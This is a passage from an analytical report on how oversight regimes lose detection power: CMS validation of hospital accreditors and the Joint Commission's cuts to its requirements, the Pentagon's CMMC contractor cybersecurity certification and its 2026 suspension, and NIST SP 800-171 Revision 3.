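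The disparity rate is the share of facilities with serious deficiencies multiplied by the share of those that the accreditor missed (0.30 × 0.63 = 0.19). It therefore falls when facilities improve, even if the accreditor doesn't. The figures for fiscal 2019, the last full year of re-inspections, show how misleading this can be:

| Type of facility | Re-inspected | With serious deficiencies | Missed by accreditor | Disparity rate | Share missed |
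|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors missed something at seven out of eight facilities with serious deficiencies, among both hospitals and home health agencies. The disparity rate is five times as high for hospitals only because home health agencies have fewer serious deficiencies, mainly since they treat patients at home and have no building to inspect.

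Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* reports that accreditors missed serious deficiencies at 38% of re-inspected hospitals in fiscal 2014, 39% in 2015 and 46% in 2016. The rate was 42% in 2019 and 45% in the first five months of fiscal 2020, when state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 19 of 40 hospitals and accreditors had missed at least one at 18 of them. CMS suspended the re-inspections on 4 March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and there are no later figures. These rates don't show a clear trend. With about 100 hospitals in each year's sample, a difference as large as the one between 38% and 46% would arise by chance about one time in four.

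### How much accreditors really missed

A miss rate of 88% overstates the problem because CMS applies an all-or-nothing rule. If state inspectors find four serious deficiencies and the accreditor found only three of them, the whole inspection counts as a miss. In fiscal 2020, the Joint Commission's disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals was 100%, based on five inspections, although some of its findings matched the state inspectors' findings at all five. The rule is more lenient about severity, since an accreditor gets credit for a matching finding even if it graded a serious deficiency as minor.

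Counting deficiencies instead of hospitals gives a better picture. These were the four conditions that state inspectors cited most often at hospitals in fiscal 2019:

| Condition | Cited by state inspectors | Missed by accreditors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical environment | 53 | 24 |
| Infection control | 17 | 11 |
| Patients' rights | 16 | 10 |
| Governing body | 13 | 7 |

Accreditors missed 52 of these 99 citations, or about half. The true share may be higher, because the state's count can include one hospital more than once. Three quarters of the physical environment problems in 2019 and 2020 concerned fire safety. State inspectors cited sprinklers 165 times in those two years, and accreditors had missed 53 of those cases, or 32%.

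Hospitals and accreditors object that a fault found 60 days after the accreditor's visit may not have existed at the time of the visit. This is plausible for infection control, which depends on what staff do from day to day, but much less plausible for a missing sprinkler or a gap in a fire barrier.

Repairs made between the two inspections are a stronger objection. Suppose 100 hospitals have a serious deficiency and the accreditor finds 60 of them. If 50 of those 60 fix the problem before the state inspectors arrive, the inspectors find 50 deficient hospitals, of which the accreditor missed 40. The apparent miss rate is 80%, but the true one is 40%. The figures on restatements can overstate the miss rate in the same way. Both they and the re-inspections can also understate it, because faults that both teams miss don't appear in the comparison.

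No one has published a correction for these effects, so the true detection power remains unsettled. But CMS's own observations of accreditors at work make a high miss rate believable. In *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the rule that changes how it supervises accreditors, CMS describes inspectors who kept to a strict timetable regardless of what they found, asked yes-or-no questions where state inspectors would investigate, and accepted spoken assurances without looking at documents. One team checked personnel files for only one practical nurse and one phlebotomist (a person who draws blood), and none for registered nurses or pharmacists. Inspectors who work this way can miss a great deal even when the accreditor's list of requirements is long and demanding.

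### From re-inspecting hospitals to watching inspectors

The rule that CMS published on 16 June 2026, which takes effect a year later, ends the 60-day re-inspections. Government inspectors will instead accompany and observe the accreditor's team. The rule also replaces the old disparity rate with a "process disparity rate", the share of Medicare conditions that the team should have examined but did not. In CMS's example, a team that examines 75 out of 100 conditions has a rate of 25%.

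CMS tried out direct observation in 2018 and 2019. The process disparity rate averaged 10% at 11 hospitals, although CMS warns against drawing conclusions from so few. This rate depends on whether the accreditor looked at the right topics, so a team that examined every condition but missed every fault would have a rate of zero. The 42% rate from re-inspections depended on whether the accreditor had found the faults, so the lower rate doesn't show that accreditors do better than people thought.

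One advantage of direct observation is that both teams see the hospital on the same day, which removes the argument about the 60-day gap. Observers can also see why a team misses things, as the pilot showed, and raise the problem on the spot. An accreditor that scores badly will have to submit a plan of correction that CMS can publish, whereas CMS used to handle such problems in conversations and letters. Observers may also dispute the accreditor's findings, and CMS then decides. A missed fault can therefore still be identified, but it doesn't count towards the new rate.

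People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, which is a weakness of the method. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best inspectors to observed visits, and it was reassured when few inspectors turned up repeatedly. That doesn't show whether an ordinary inspector works as usual when observed. Observations may also be rarer than re-inspections were. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* says CMS expected to do fewer of them. The agency restarted the pilot in October 2023, but the 2026 rule refers to a time "once the DOVS program resumes" (direct observation validation survey), which implies it had stopped again.

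The organisations under assessment asked for the re-inspections to end. CMS's proposed rule of February 2024 would have kept them alongside direct observation. Most commenters on this part urged CMS to phase them out, and it did so in the final rule. The American Hospital Association (AHA) had called for a move to direct observation. This change is better evidence of lobbying than any in the history of Auditing Standard 5, because the proposal shows what CMS would have done otherwise. It isn't conclusive, because CMS had been testing a replacement since 2018 and some of the objections had merit.

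CMS's stated reason for the change is to spare hospitals two full inspections within 60 days. That is a nuisance for the hospitals affected, but state inspectors re-inspected only 99 of 3,332 accredited hospitals in fiscal 2019, so an average hospital could expect it about once in 34 years. Commenters also raised the shortage of state inspectors, which is a more convincing argument about burden.

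CMS had already dropped its other scores for accreditors. It retired five performance measures for fiscal 2020 because accreditors consistently scored well on them, and it retired the last one in July 2020. Most of the measures concerned paperwork, such as whether letters to hospitals were complete, but one tracked whether accreditors turned away new applicants with serious deficiencies. Accreditors had averaged between 95% and 99% on that measure. Scores that high do little to rank accreditors, but the measure would still reveal an accreditor that began to let such applicants through.

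State inspectors still investigate complaints about accredited hospitals, and do so far more often than they ever re-inspected them. They made 3,266 complaint visits to hospitals in fiscal 2021. Complaints lead inspectors to different faults, since patients notice when a nurse doesn't come but few would notice a gap in a fire barrier. On complaint visits between 2019 and 2021, inspectors most often cited the conditions on patients' rights and nursing. The physical environment, the most common problem in the re-inspections, was not among the top five.

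Other parts of the rule should make accreditation stricter. Inspectors must take CMS's online training. Accreditors may not sell consulting to a hospital before its initial inspection or in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, with limited exceptions. If CMS expels a hospital from Medicare for unsafe care, the accreditor must withdraw its accreditation within five business days. CMS had found that some expelled hospitals kept their accreditation and could still advertise it.

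### The Joint Commission halves its list

The Joint Commission's requirements include the federal minimum and its own additions. It has been cutting them for a decade. Relias Media's *The Joint Commission Eliminates 131 Requirements* (2016) reports an early round of cuts, which removed items that were duplicates, concerned matters best left to the hospital, or rarely led to a finding. One deleted item required infection control plans to include a written description of the review process.

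A larger review began in 2022. It covered requirements that went "above and beyond" the Medicare conditions, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission reviews and revises accreditation requirements* (2022). The Joint Commission's *Reducing the Burden* (2023) describes the removal of 168 requirements and gives the criteria for the items it reviewed first:

- The item didn't support a Medicare or state regulation.
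- It had been in force for at least three years.
- Inspectors had recorded a failure five times or fewer in full inspections from 2017 to 2019.

The Joint Commission then looked into why hospitals rarely failed each item. One possible reason was that they had adopted the practice as standard. In a second round in August 2023, it eliminated or merged more than 200 further requirements across all its programmes, which also cover facilities such as nursing homes and laboratories (Joint Commission, 2023). It later put the total for the year at 400.

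On 30 June 2025, the Joint Commission announced its biggest cut, removing another 714 requirements from its hospital programme with effect from 1 January 2026 (*Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation*, 2025). *The Joint Commission reduces standards by 50%* (McMorrow, 2025) reports that the list shrank from 1,551 items to 774, a difference of 777. The two sources may count new or merged items differently, but either figure is about half the list.

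The announcement says the items were deleted mainly to reduce burden and describes them as standards "whose time has passed". It doesn't give numerical criteria like those of 2023. The new manual separates the Medicare conditions from the Joint Commission's additional requirements, which it groups under 14 National Performance Goals.

Hospitals didn't need to lobby for the cut in the usual sense, because they are the Joint Commission's customers and can move to a competitor. According to the announcement, healthcare leaders from across the country contributed to the design. In it, the head of one hospital group welcomes the change as something that systems like hers had long needed. The people who had to pass the inspections therefore helped to shorten them, though that doesn't make the cut a bad one.

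### What the cut removed

The Joint Commission can't drop the substance of a Medicare condition without risking its approval from CMS. An item that disappeared must therefore have gone beyond the federal minimum, repeated another item, or been merged into a broader one. All the items that met the 2022 review's criteria went beyond the federal minimum, because the first criterion excluded any item that supported a Medicare regulation.

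It is less clear how many of the 714 removed items were deleted outright and how many were merged into others. ASHE, a professional society for hospital facilities managers, maintains in *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates* (2025) that the requirements on buildings and fire safety "have been consolidated, not eliminated". The revision cut 48% of these 396 requirements, or about 190. If ASHE is right, roughly a quarter of the 714 removals were mergers that left the substance largely intact.

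Merging requirements can still affect what inspectors find. A hospital that used to receive four findings for four related faults may now receive one, which lowers the resolution of the results. An inspector working from one broad requirement also has fewer prompts and has to remember what to check. But broad requirements may discourage the yes-or-no style of inspection that CMS criticised.

Accreditors missed 11 of the 17 serious infection control deficiencies that state inspectors found in 2019. In a separate revision, the Joint Commission removed 70% of its infection control items and added two standards on preparing for especially dangerous infectious diseases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission chops 70% of performance elements for infection control accreditation*. The commission said the deleted items added no value and that it wanted to align the rest more closely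 with regulation.

The disparity rate could not have shown the loss of any item that went beyond the federal minimum, even if the re-inspections had continued. State inspectors check only the Medicare conditions, and CMS compares the accreditor's findings with theirs. If the Joint Commission deleted a requirement of its own that caught a dangerous practice at 20 hospitals a year, it would no longer detect that practice, but its disparity rate would stay the same. The rate might even improve, because its inspectors would have more time for the Medicare conditions.

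CMS says that requirements beyond the minimum promote patient safety, but it lets accreditors decide whether to have any. The 2026 rule will make such requirements easier to identify, because accreditors must adopt the wording of the Medicare conditions as their minimum standard and submit a table to CMS that marks where their own standards go further. The Joint Commission's standards have also been free to search online since July 2025, so outsiders can follow later cuts more easily.

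### The case for a shorter list

The best argument for the cut is that inspectors have limited time. A team with 100 working hours in a hospital would have less than four minutes per item to cover 1,551 items, but nearly eight to cover 774. CMS found several cases in which inspectors reviewed too few records, apparently because they ran out of time.

The gain in attention wouldn't have to be large to make up for the deleted items. Suppose those items accounted for 5% of all faults, and inspectors caught half of the faults of every kind. To find as many faults as before, they would have to catch 53% of the remaining ones (0.50 / 0.95), which seems achievable with twice the time per item. But this calculation treats all faults as equally serious, and the change would not be worthwhile if the deleted items covered some of the most dangerous ones.

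The argument also depends on the Joint Commission's evidence that the deleted items accounted for few faults, which under its 2023 criteria came from its own inspectors' findings. Nearly 3,000 hospitals are inspected once every three years, so five recorded failures correspond to about one hospital in 600. But the re-inspections suggest that accreditors missed around half of the serious deficiencies in the areas where state inspectors found the most. If accreditors were no better at spotting failures of the deleted items, the true rate was at least one in 300, and it could be much higher for items that inspectors marked as met based on a spoken assurance.

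The Joint Commission also wants to rely more on outcomes, such as how patients fare after surgery, and less on whether a hospital has the right procedures. Its affiliate, the National Quality Forum, is starting with certifications for maternity care, hip and knee procedures, spine procedures and cardiovascular care. Outcome data could reveal bad care that no checklist would catch. They are less useful for rare disasters, because defective sprinklers don't affect a hospital's outcomes until there is a fire.

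Federal re-inspection data can't show whether the shorter list has made inspections better or worse. The latest figures are from March 2020, almost six years before the cut took effect. CMS has said its next report to Congress will cover 2022 to 2024, which is also too early. By the time the 2026 rule takes effect, there will no longer be a re-inspection programme to restart.

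## Cybersecurity certification of US defence contractors

Most US defence contractors have vouched for their own computer security. The Department of Defense (DoD) buys from about 200,000 companies. Many hold *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which is unclassified material that law or government policy protects, such as technical data on weapons. Since the end of 2017, DoD has required contractors that store CUI to meet 110 security requirements from SP 800-171, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

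Companies accepted these requirements by signing a contract, and DoD rarely checked compliance. In 2019 DoD announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires a company to pass an assessment before it can win a contract. DoD scaled back the programme in November 2021, before it had taken full effect. In July 2026 DoD suspended the phase that would have brought in outside assessors on a large scale.

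### What government auditors found

The main evidence for creating the programme is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors tested security at nine contractors and found faults at all nine. These were the most common:

| Fault | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Accounts didn't lock soon enough after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
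| No consistent multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Passwords too weak | 7 |
| Known vulnerabilities not fixed in time | 6 |
| CUI on removable media not protected | 6 |

The figures for lockouts and passwords are open to dispute. The auditors wanted contractors to use DoD's own settings, such as passwords of at least 15 characters, but the office of DoD's chief information officer replied that the government's rules on CUI prohibited such a demand. The finding on multifactor authentication is harder to dispute because the 110 requirements include multifactor authentication, which means logging in with a physical token or similar device as well as a password.

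The auditors examined only nine contractors and didn't choose them at random. But if they had been a random sample, finding faults at all nine would make it unlikely that fewer than about 70% of contractors had faults.

Some of the contractors' explanations show how a self-assessment can be inaccurate without anyone lying. One company thought multifactor authentication was unnecessary because its building was well guarded. A system administrator at another believed it wasn't standard for small businesses and said it caused them financial hardship. A manager who held either view could mark the requirement as met or irrelevant.

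DoD also had trouble identifying which companies should be in scope. Its contracting offices didn't always know which contracts involved CUI, and often didn't mark the documents that contained it. A company that doesn't know it holds CUI has no reason to assess itself against the 110 requirements.

Contractors still implemented the requirements inconsistently, and the DoD Office of Inspector General issued five audit reports on the problem between 2018 and 2023. *Reality Check*, which Cybersecurity Ventures published, analysed private assessments covering only companies that knew about the rules and wanted to comply. It found that these companies had implemented 39% of the requirements on average.

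In 2019 DoD set up its own assessment centre, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). According to *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center* (Doubleday, 2020), the centre assigns "high" confidence to a company's score after an on-site inspection and "medium" after a review of documents with interviews. The Code of Federal Regulations' *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2022) assigns "low" confidence to a self-assessment "because it is a self-generated score".

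The scoring method is the same in all three cases. Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a company that meets every requirement scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points depending on its importance, so the score can fall as low as −203.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

DoD published version 1.0 of CMMC in January 2020 and announced version 2.0 in November 2021. The final rule for version 2.0 followed in October 2024.

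| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five | Three |
| Items at each level | 17, 72, 130, 156 and 171 | 15, 110 and 134 |
| Source of items | Federal rules, NIST, other standards and the programme itself | Federal rules and NIST only |
| Maturity processes | Level 2 and above | None |
| Assessor | Outside assessor at every level | Level 1: the company itself. Level 2: the company or an outside assessor. Level 3: DIBCAC |
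| Unmet items | None allowed | Some allowed for up to 180 days |

Each contract names the level a company needs. Under version 1.0, companies with CUI needed Level 3, which contained the 110 NIST requirements and 20 additional practices. Under version 2.0, they need at least Level 2, which contains only the 110 requirements. (NIST has since published a shorter revision of its list, discussed in the next section, but CMMC still uses the older one.) Level 1 went from 17 items to 15 without dropping any requirements, because version 1.0 had split one of the 15 federal requirements into three.

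The maturity processes concerned whether a company's security was an established routine. At Level 3, a company needed a written policy, documented practices and a resourced plan in each of 17 areas, such as access control, for a total of 51 checks. This was more than twice the number of deleted practices. Most of these checks concerned paperwork, which a company can produce without being secure. But a company with no plan or budget for security is more likely to let it lapse between assessments.

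### Which cut lost the most

The 20 deleted practices included regular tests of data backups, spam filtering and protection against forged email. NIST's list concentrates on keeping information confidential. It requires companies to protect any CUI in their backups, but it doesn't require them to be able to restore their data. A contractor that would lose its production files in a ransomware attack can therefore pass a version 2.0 assessment, however good the assessor is.

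It is hard to tell how often contractors would have failed the deleted practices. In *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) ‐ Assessments*, government assessors Henderson and Spence (2022) list the ten requirements that contractors failed most often, led by approved encryption and multifactor authentication. All ten are still in version 2.0, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the assessors were checking companies against the NIST list and, like the state inspectors who re-inspected hospitals, couldn't record failures of anything outside it.

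Deleting Levels 2 and 4 probably did little harm. They mainly prepared companies for the levels above, and a contracting officer needs to know only whether a company has reached the level the contract requires. DoD also keeps companies' numerical scores, which, if accurate, distinguish contractors more finely than five levels could.

That makes the replacement of outside assessors the most important change to examine. To compare it with the deletion of items, suppose a company has one fault, equally likely to fall under any of the 130 practices in the old Level 3. An outside assessor finds the fault with probability d, and the company reports it in its own assessment with probability s.

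- If DoD keeps outside assessors but deletes 20 practices, the detection power is 110/130 × d = 0.85d.
- If DoD keeps all 130 practices but lets companies assess themselves, the detection power is s.

Self-assessment therefore causes the greater loss if companies report fewer than 85% as many faults as an outside assessor would find. If the 51 maturity checks are also counted as items, the break-even point falls to 61% (110/181).

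DIBCAC has been well placed to measure this ratio. *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment Lessons Learned* (Mason and Salmon, 2020) describes a plan to calculate the gap between each company's self-assessed score and its final score. Two years later, Henderson and Spence compare average original and updated scores. Without a reliable average, the ratio has to be estimated from less direct evidence.

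In the largest known gap, the contractor MORSE Corp reported a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). MORSE had deducted only 6 of the 252 points it should have, or about 2%. It paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that deceive it. The case is far from typical, since most companies don't end up in a settlement.

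Companies that have hired an outside assessor are a less extreme group. In August 2026 MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported a survey in which 63% of such companies said they had passed at the first attempt. The other 37% had presumably expected to pass, since nearly all the companies had paid a consultant or service provider to help them prepare. They also had more reason than most to look for their own faults, because they knew an assessor was coming.

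The 2019 audit also supports this. All nine contractors had accepted the 110 requirements, but seven didn't consistently use multifactor authentication, which an outsider can check by watching somebody log in. The combined evidence suggests that companies report well under 85% of the faults an outsider would find, and quite possibly under 61%. If so, removing outside assessors is the most damaging cut for most kinds of fault, while deleting items is worse for the few faults that only those items covered.

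The gap is even wider for badly run companies. If a company fails five of the 130 practices at random, the chance that all five are among the 20 deleted practices is about one in 18,000. A self-assessment can easily miss all five, because the same manager usually answers every question.

Version 2.0 kept outside assessors for some companies, however. Under the final rule, companies that handle defence-related CUI would still need an outside assessment every three years. Companies with only basic contract information, which have 15 requirements to meet, could assess themselves, as could some with less sensitive CUI. The rule also lets a company win a contract with 80% of the maximum score, but only if the missing requirements are of a permitted kind and a second assessment confirms the fixes within 180 days. For the information that matters most, version 2.0 as written kept most of the original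 power to detect weaknesses. The suspension in 2026 removed that power before most companies had been assessed by an outsider.

### The suspension of July 2026

DoD planned to introduce the requirements over three years. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessments. Phase 2, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessments in most contracts that involve defence-related CUI.

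The number of assessors was a problem from the start. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors as of December 2025. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), estimates that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment. It forecasts 135 assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. At that point, 92 firms would each have to do about 48 assessments a year, or about one a week. The forecast appears to cover only medium and large companies, but about three quarters of the industry is made up of small ones.

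GAO found that DoD had no plan for what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials replied that the supply of assessors was outside their control, and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. DoD accepted its recommendation to plan for such risks. In May, Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported experts' view that the programme needed thousands of assessors and had only about 100. (The lower figure is close to GAO's count of firms, so it probably understates the number of people.)

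On 13 July DoD suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. Officials said they wanted to keep companies in the defence industry and reduce red tape without weakening security, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Government research had suggested that Phase 2 would drive many businesses out. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the reasons as prohibitive costs and the shortage of assessors.

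The 110 requirements still apply. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that DoD says it will enforce them through self-assessments and selected government assessments. But DIBCAC had assessed only 357 organisations by October 2024, after a little over five years, or about 67 a year. At that rate, it would take about 125 years to assess each of the 8,350 medium and large companies once. DIBCAC gives priority to critical programmes, so it will probably visit a major weapons maker much sooner than that, but an ordinary supplier will probably never be assessed.

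DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argues that an assessment shows only how secure a company is on a particular day, whereas threats change constantly. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but it also applies to self-assessments, which can be just as old at Level 2. The criticism supports more frequent outside checks, some of which already exist. The National Security Agency offers contractors free scans of the internet-facing parts of their networks, which can reveal an unpatched server at any time. About 1,300 participants used them in August 2025. These scans can't show whether a company protects its removable media or reviews its logs, so they could replace only part of an assessment.

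Davies also complains that CMMC covers only data and has nothing on making a production line resilient to attack. The next version may add items on resilience if the task force acts on this. The backup tests that DoD deleted in 2021 would have addressed a small part of the problem.

In late October, the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). DoD had apparently not decided by early December whether outside assessments would return.

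### Scores rise while confidence falls

In August 2026 the consultancy CyberSheath published its annual survey of defence contractors. The average self-assessed score had risen from +33 to +51, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. But the share of contractors with high confidence in their self-assessments fell from 89% to 65% over the past year, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It had been 94% in 2024.

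Contractors may be knowingly inflating their scores. A high score helps to win contracts, and the suspension makes it less likely that anyone will check. But confidence could also fall because companies have learned more about the requirements, even if their security has improved. The survey can't separate these explanations. CyberSheath also sells compliance services and benefits if contractors worry about their scores.

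A survey from the same month by a second vendor, Kiteworks, which sells data security software, found that 96% of contractors were confident that their score would survive a review, MeriTalk reported. Only 60% had a current score on file with DoD, so at least 36% were confident about a score that was out of date or didn't exist. Among the organisations with the weakest compliance, 80% were confident, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*. CyberSheath's figure of 65% may be lower because it counts only "high" confidence. In both surveys, a contractor's confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether its score is right.

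The average self-assessment score of +51 shows that self-assessments have some value. The average contractor reports unmet requirements worth 59 points, which puts it well below the 88 needed to win a Level 2 contract. The average also helps illustrate the break-even point. If companies reported 85% of the points an outsider would deduct, outside assessors would lower the average score by only about ten points, to +41. At 61%, they would lower it by 38 points, to +13, compared with a difference of 246 points for MORSE.

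Fear of prosecution may keep some companies honest. In the Kiteworks survey, 84% were concerned about liability under the False Claims Act for an inaccurate score, and 92% had already sought a legal or compliance review. This deterrent works best against deliberate lies and does less about the manager who sincerely believes that a guarded building makes multifactor authentication unnecessary. The government also cannot bring a case until somebody discovers the false score.

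### Burden, lobbying and the assessors' interests

Companies complained about version 1.0 from the beginning. DoD received about 750 public comments on the interim rule of September 2020 and began its internal review in March 2021. According to GAO, companies objected to the framework's complexity, the number of requirements and, above all, the cost of outside assessments. Many of these concerns came from small businesses. Version 2.0 addressed all the objections by reducing the number of levels and items and allowing more self-assessment. Edwards (2024), in *Pentagon Unveils CMMC Program Final Rule*, describes the cut from five levels to three as a way to streamline compliance for small and medium-sized businesses.

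This close match is consistent with lobbying, but the objections about burden were also true. DoD estimates that a version 2.0 assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Over three years, the highest figure is about $39,000 a year, which is a lot for a machine shop with a few small defence contracts. DoD also kept outside assessors for defence-related CUI in 2021, although their cost had drawn the loudest complaints.

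Learning from experience explains little of the first revision. When version 1.0 came out, DoD planned to include it in only ten contracts that year, so there was hardly any record of which items predicted security failures. DoD could reasonably decide that a programme meant to verify existing rules shouldn't add its own, but that decision concerns the programme's purpose and doesn't show that backup tests were useless.

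The cost argument in 2026 should separate the cost of compliance from the cost of assessment. SC Media cites an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses to achieve compliance, but companies with CUI have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, regardless of CMMC or its suspension. A company that already complies therefore saves only the cost of the assessment, and any company that saves more does so by continuing not to meet requirements it has already agreed to. If many small suppliers would rather leave than face an assessor, some of them probably can't afford the security that DoD thought it was already getting. That may be a good reason to change the requirements or subsidise compliance, but if DoD leaves them in force without checking, it won't get that security or have accurate information about what is missing.

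The task force received more than 1,100 responses to its request for information, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. The responses can't have caused the pause, since DoD asked for them afterward. They are also a poor measure of opinion, because some came from groups that answered jointly and many respondents would have had to pay for assessments. For example, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that an association of universities asked for more flexible requirements and greater access to DoD's compliance experts.

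Supporters of certification have interests too. Assessment firms had to pass a government assessment before they could start work, and the suspension took away much of the demand they had prepared for. They asked Davies how DoD would now prove that contractors were following federal policy. The question suits their business, but DoD doesn't have an answer yet; Davies said the department still had to resolve it. Arrington, a former DoD chief information officer, argues against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). She led the creation of the programme, so she has her reputation at stake, though not necessarily money.

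The shortage of assessors is the most convincing reason for delaying Phase 2, but DoD could still use outside checks during the delay. It could keep self-assessment as the rule and send outside assessors to a random 10% of the 8,350 medium and large companies each year. That would take 835 assessments, or about nine for each of the 92 assessment firms. A company would have a 27% chance of being assessed within three years (1 − 0.9³), compared with about 2% at DIBCAC's past rate. DoD could also use the results to calculate the current average gap between self-reported and verified scores.

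## Security and reliability standards shortened by stated criteria

In May 2024 NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171, the list of security requirements for US defence contractors, which cut the number of requirements by 12%, from 110 to 97. But the number of separate points an assessor must verify rose by 32%, from 320 to 422, according to Summit 7's *Understanding NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3 with Dr. Ron Ross*. CMMC, the certification programme for these contractors, still uses Revision 2.

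NIST calls these points determination statements. In *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, Ross and Pillitteri (2024) use the requirement on privileged accounts (those with administrator powers) as an example. An assessor must determine whether the company has defined who may hold such an account, whether only those people hold one, and whether they use an ordinary account for everyday work.

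The list shrank from 110 requirements to 97, mainly because NIST merged related ones. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), NIST says it also removed outdated and redundant requirements, and added others because the larger federal catalogue behind the list had changed. Nineteen requirements are new, including an incident response plan and controls on outside service providers, so 32 of the old ones no longer stand on their own. GovWin's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* counts 33. A single requirement can now be long, such as the one on managing user accounts, which has eight parts.

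This makes results from the two revisions hard to compare. The average requirement now has 4.4 determination statements, up from 2.9. Suppose a company fails a random 3% of the statements, and failing any statement means failing the whole requirement. The company would fail about nine of the 110 requirements in Revision 2 and about 12 of the 97 in Revision 3, with the same security.

An assessment with 422 determination statements doesn't necessarily detect more than one with 320, because some of the statements only establish that the company has written something down. Ron Ross, who co-wrote both revisions, told Summit 7 that NIST never counts determination statements and that he was surprised how many people do. The increase seems to be a by-product of more specific wording.

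### Two requirements that contractors often failed

Government assessors had found that defence contractors failed the requirements on approved encryption and multifactor authentication more often than any others. NIST made the authentication requirement stricter and the encryption requirement more flexible.

CSF Tools' *03.05.03* gives the old and new wording on multifactor authentication. Revision 2 required it for administrators wherever they logged in, but for ordinary users only when they logged in over a network. Revision 3 has a shorter sentence that requires it for both, wherever they log in.

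The old encryption rule required cryptography validated under a federal standard, meaning that an accredited laboratory had tested it. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) instead requires companies to implement "the following types of cryptography" and leaves a blank. NIST still recommends validated cryptography, but only in a nonbinding discussion. In *NIST Releases Final Versions of SP 800-171 Rev. 3*, FutureFeed expects the change to make compliance easier.

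The amount of detection power lost depends on who fills in the blank. If a government agency writes "validated cryptography", the requirement is unchanged. If the company fills it in, it can name whatever it already uses, and an assessor can then check only that the company does use it.

The old failure rate doesn't show whether the change was a mistake. A company with sound encryption but no validation failed the requirement just like a company with weak encryption, so the rate overstates how much information was exposed. NIST could have asked assessors how many failures were of each kind. In explaining the revision, it cited public comments and seven years of experience, but no failure counts.

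### Requirements with blanks

NIST calls such a blank an *organisation-defined parameter*. A federal agency or group of agencies can set the value. If none does, the company must set it, and the value then becomes part of the requirement.

For example, the standard requires companies to disable user accounts after a period of inactivity but lets each company set the period. One company could choose 30 days and another a year. Both would pass if they kept to their own limits, although an attacker would have much longer to exploit a forgotten account at the second company. A customer comparing their results would need to know the limits they chose as well as whether they passed.

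The blanks make assessors more consistent, but they make companies less comparable unless one agency sets the values for everybody. Commenters had told NIST that assessors interpreted vague requirements differently. Revision 3 drops the word "periodically", which Revision 2 often used, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3*. Once a company has a stated limit of 30 days, two assessors should reach the same verdict on it. The Department of Defense published its own values in April 2025, according to Petronella Tech's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*. Those values should make defence contractors largely comparable again if CMMC adopts Revision 3.

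A company that supplies several agencies could still face conflicting parameter values. Mondaq reports that NIST cut the number of parameters to 34 in its final draft, apparently because industry had raised this concern, then restored 15 in the final text, for a total of 49. Summit 7's *NIST 800-171 Revision 3* counts 88 parameters, probably because it counts every blank separately (the requirement on user accounts has six). Adding these to the 422 determination statements, it arrives at 510 points to verify.

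Before Revision 3, NIST expected companies to have some basic controls, such as written security policies, without listing them as requirements. Commenters reported that companies were not implementing some of these controls and that nobody was assessing them, so Revision 3 explicitly requires policies and procedures. Any owner who deletes an item because "everyone does it anyway", one of the explanations the Joint Commission considered for requirements that hospitals rarely failed, runs the same risk.

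Otherwise, the choice of requirements rests on expert judgment. NIST starts from its federal catalogue and drops controls that are mainly the government's responsibility, don't directly protect confidentiality, or overlap with others. These criteria are public, but experts have to apply them. Ross describes the result as a "tradespace decision", the kind of compromise engineers make when they design a system. NIST still leaves out contingency planning because it concerns the availability of information, not its confidentiality.

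### Merging without deleting in ISO/IEC 27001

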